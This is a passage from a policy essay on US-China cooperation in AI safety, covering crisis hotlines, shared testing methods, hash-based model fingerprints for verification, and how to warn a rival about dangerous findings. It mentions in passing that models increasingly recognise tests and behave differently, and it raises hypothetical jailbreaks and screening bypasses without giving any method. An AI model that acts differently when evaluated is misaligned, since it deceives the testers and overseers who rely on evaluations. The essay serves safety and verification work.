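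A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In August 2022 China suspended a hotline because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. An AI channel would be more reliable if both governments agreed to keep it open during other disputes and tested it regularly with routine messages. Officials who already know each other from such messages are more likely to believe an urgent one.

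#### Evaluation methods and verification tools

General advice on testing is easy to share, and much of it is already public, such as the Network's first guidance document and Britain's free testing software. Chinese and American testers could compare how they calibrate an AI judge against human markers or how many times they repeat a task. Both also face models that increasingly recognise a test and behave differently, and they could work on that problem together. The exact test questions should stay secret, as they do among allies.

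Verification tools are worth developing together because neither side will trust a tool that the other built alone. One simple tool is a digital fingerprint of a model. When testers examine the model, they run its weights through a hash function to get a short code. Later, an inspector does the same to the model the company is using. Changing even one weight changes the code, so matching codes show that the company is using the model that was tested. The inspector can't learn anything useful about the weights from the code.

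The method is secure even if everybody knows how it works, like NIST's encryption standards, so publishing it doesn't weaken it. But an inspector needs access to the company's computers, or to a tamper-proof device in them, and secrets could leak through that access. The fingerprint also can't rule out a second, untested model in another building. Sacks is right that tools like this are not yet enough to enforce a broad treaty. That is a reason to work on them now, since the research doesn't require either country to promise anything.

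#### Results and dangerous findings

The two countries could go as far as running a small joint test of open-weight models. Each could download the same Chinese model and the same American one, run an agreed set of harmless tasks in English and Chinese with identical settings, and exchange scores. Neither would have to hand over a model. Bengio and colleagues call the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, because the models spread across borders and nobody can recall them. They estimate that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, so a dangerous ability in a closed American model may soon be available to anyone.

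Results on unreleased models are different because they often belong to the developer, and each government would learn from them how close its rival is, which could make the race more dangerous. The House bill on the American centre would also bar it from exchanging information with institutes in countries that US law treats as adversaries. If Congress passes that rule without an exception for safety, even harmless comparisons of method would have to go through diplomats, who are less likely to notice a technical error. Chinese experts may also doubt the American centre's results because its staff report informally to the White House.

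The hardest cases are findings such as a jailbreak that works on every model or a new way to make a pathogen. A government could still warn its rival that a danger exists and explain the defence. If a model had found a way to get an order for dangerous DNA past the screening at companies that make DNA, the warning could list the changes those companies should make and leave out the sequence. A reader might work backwards from the defence to the attack, so the sender would have to judge whether the rival's laboratories were likely to find the method anyway. Saying nothing is also risky, because an outbreak that started in one country would soon reach the other.
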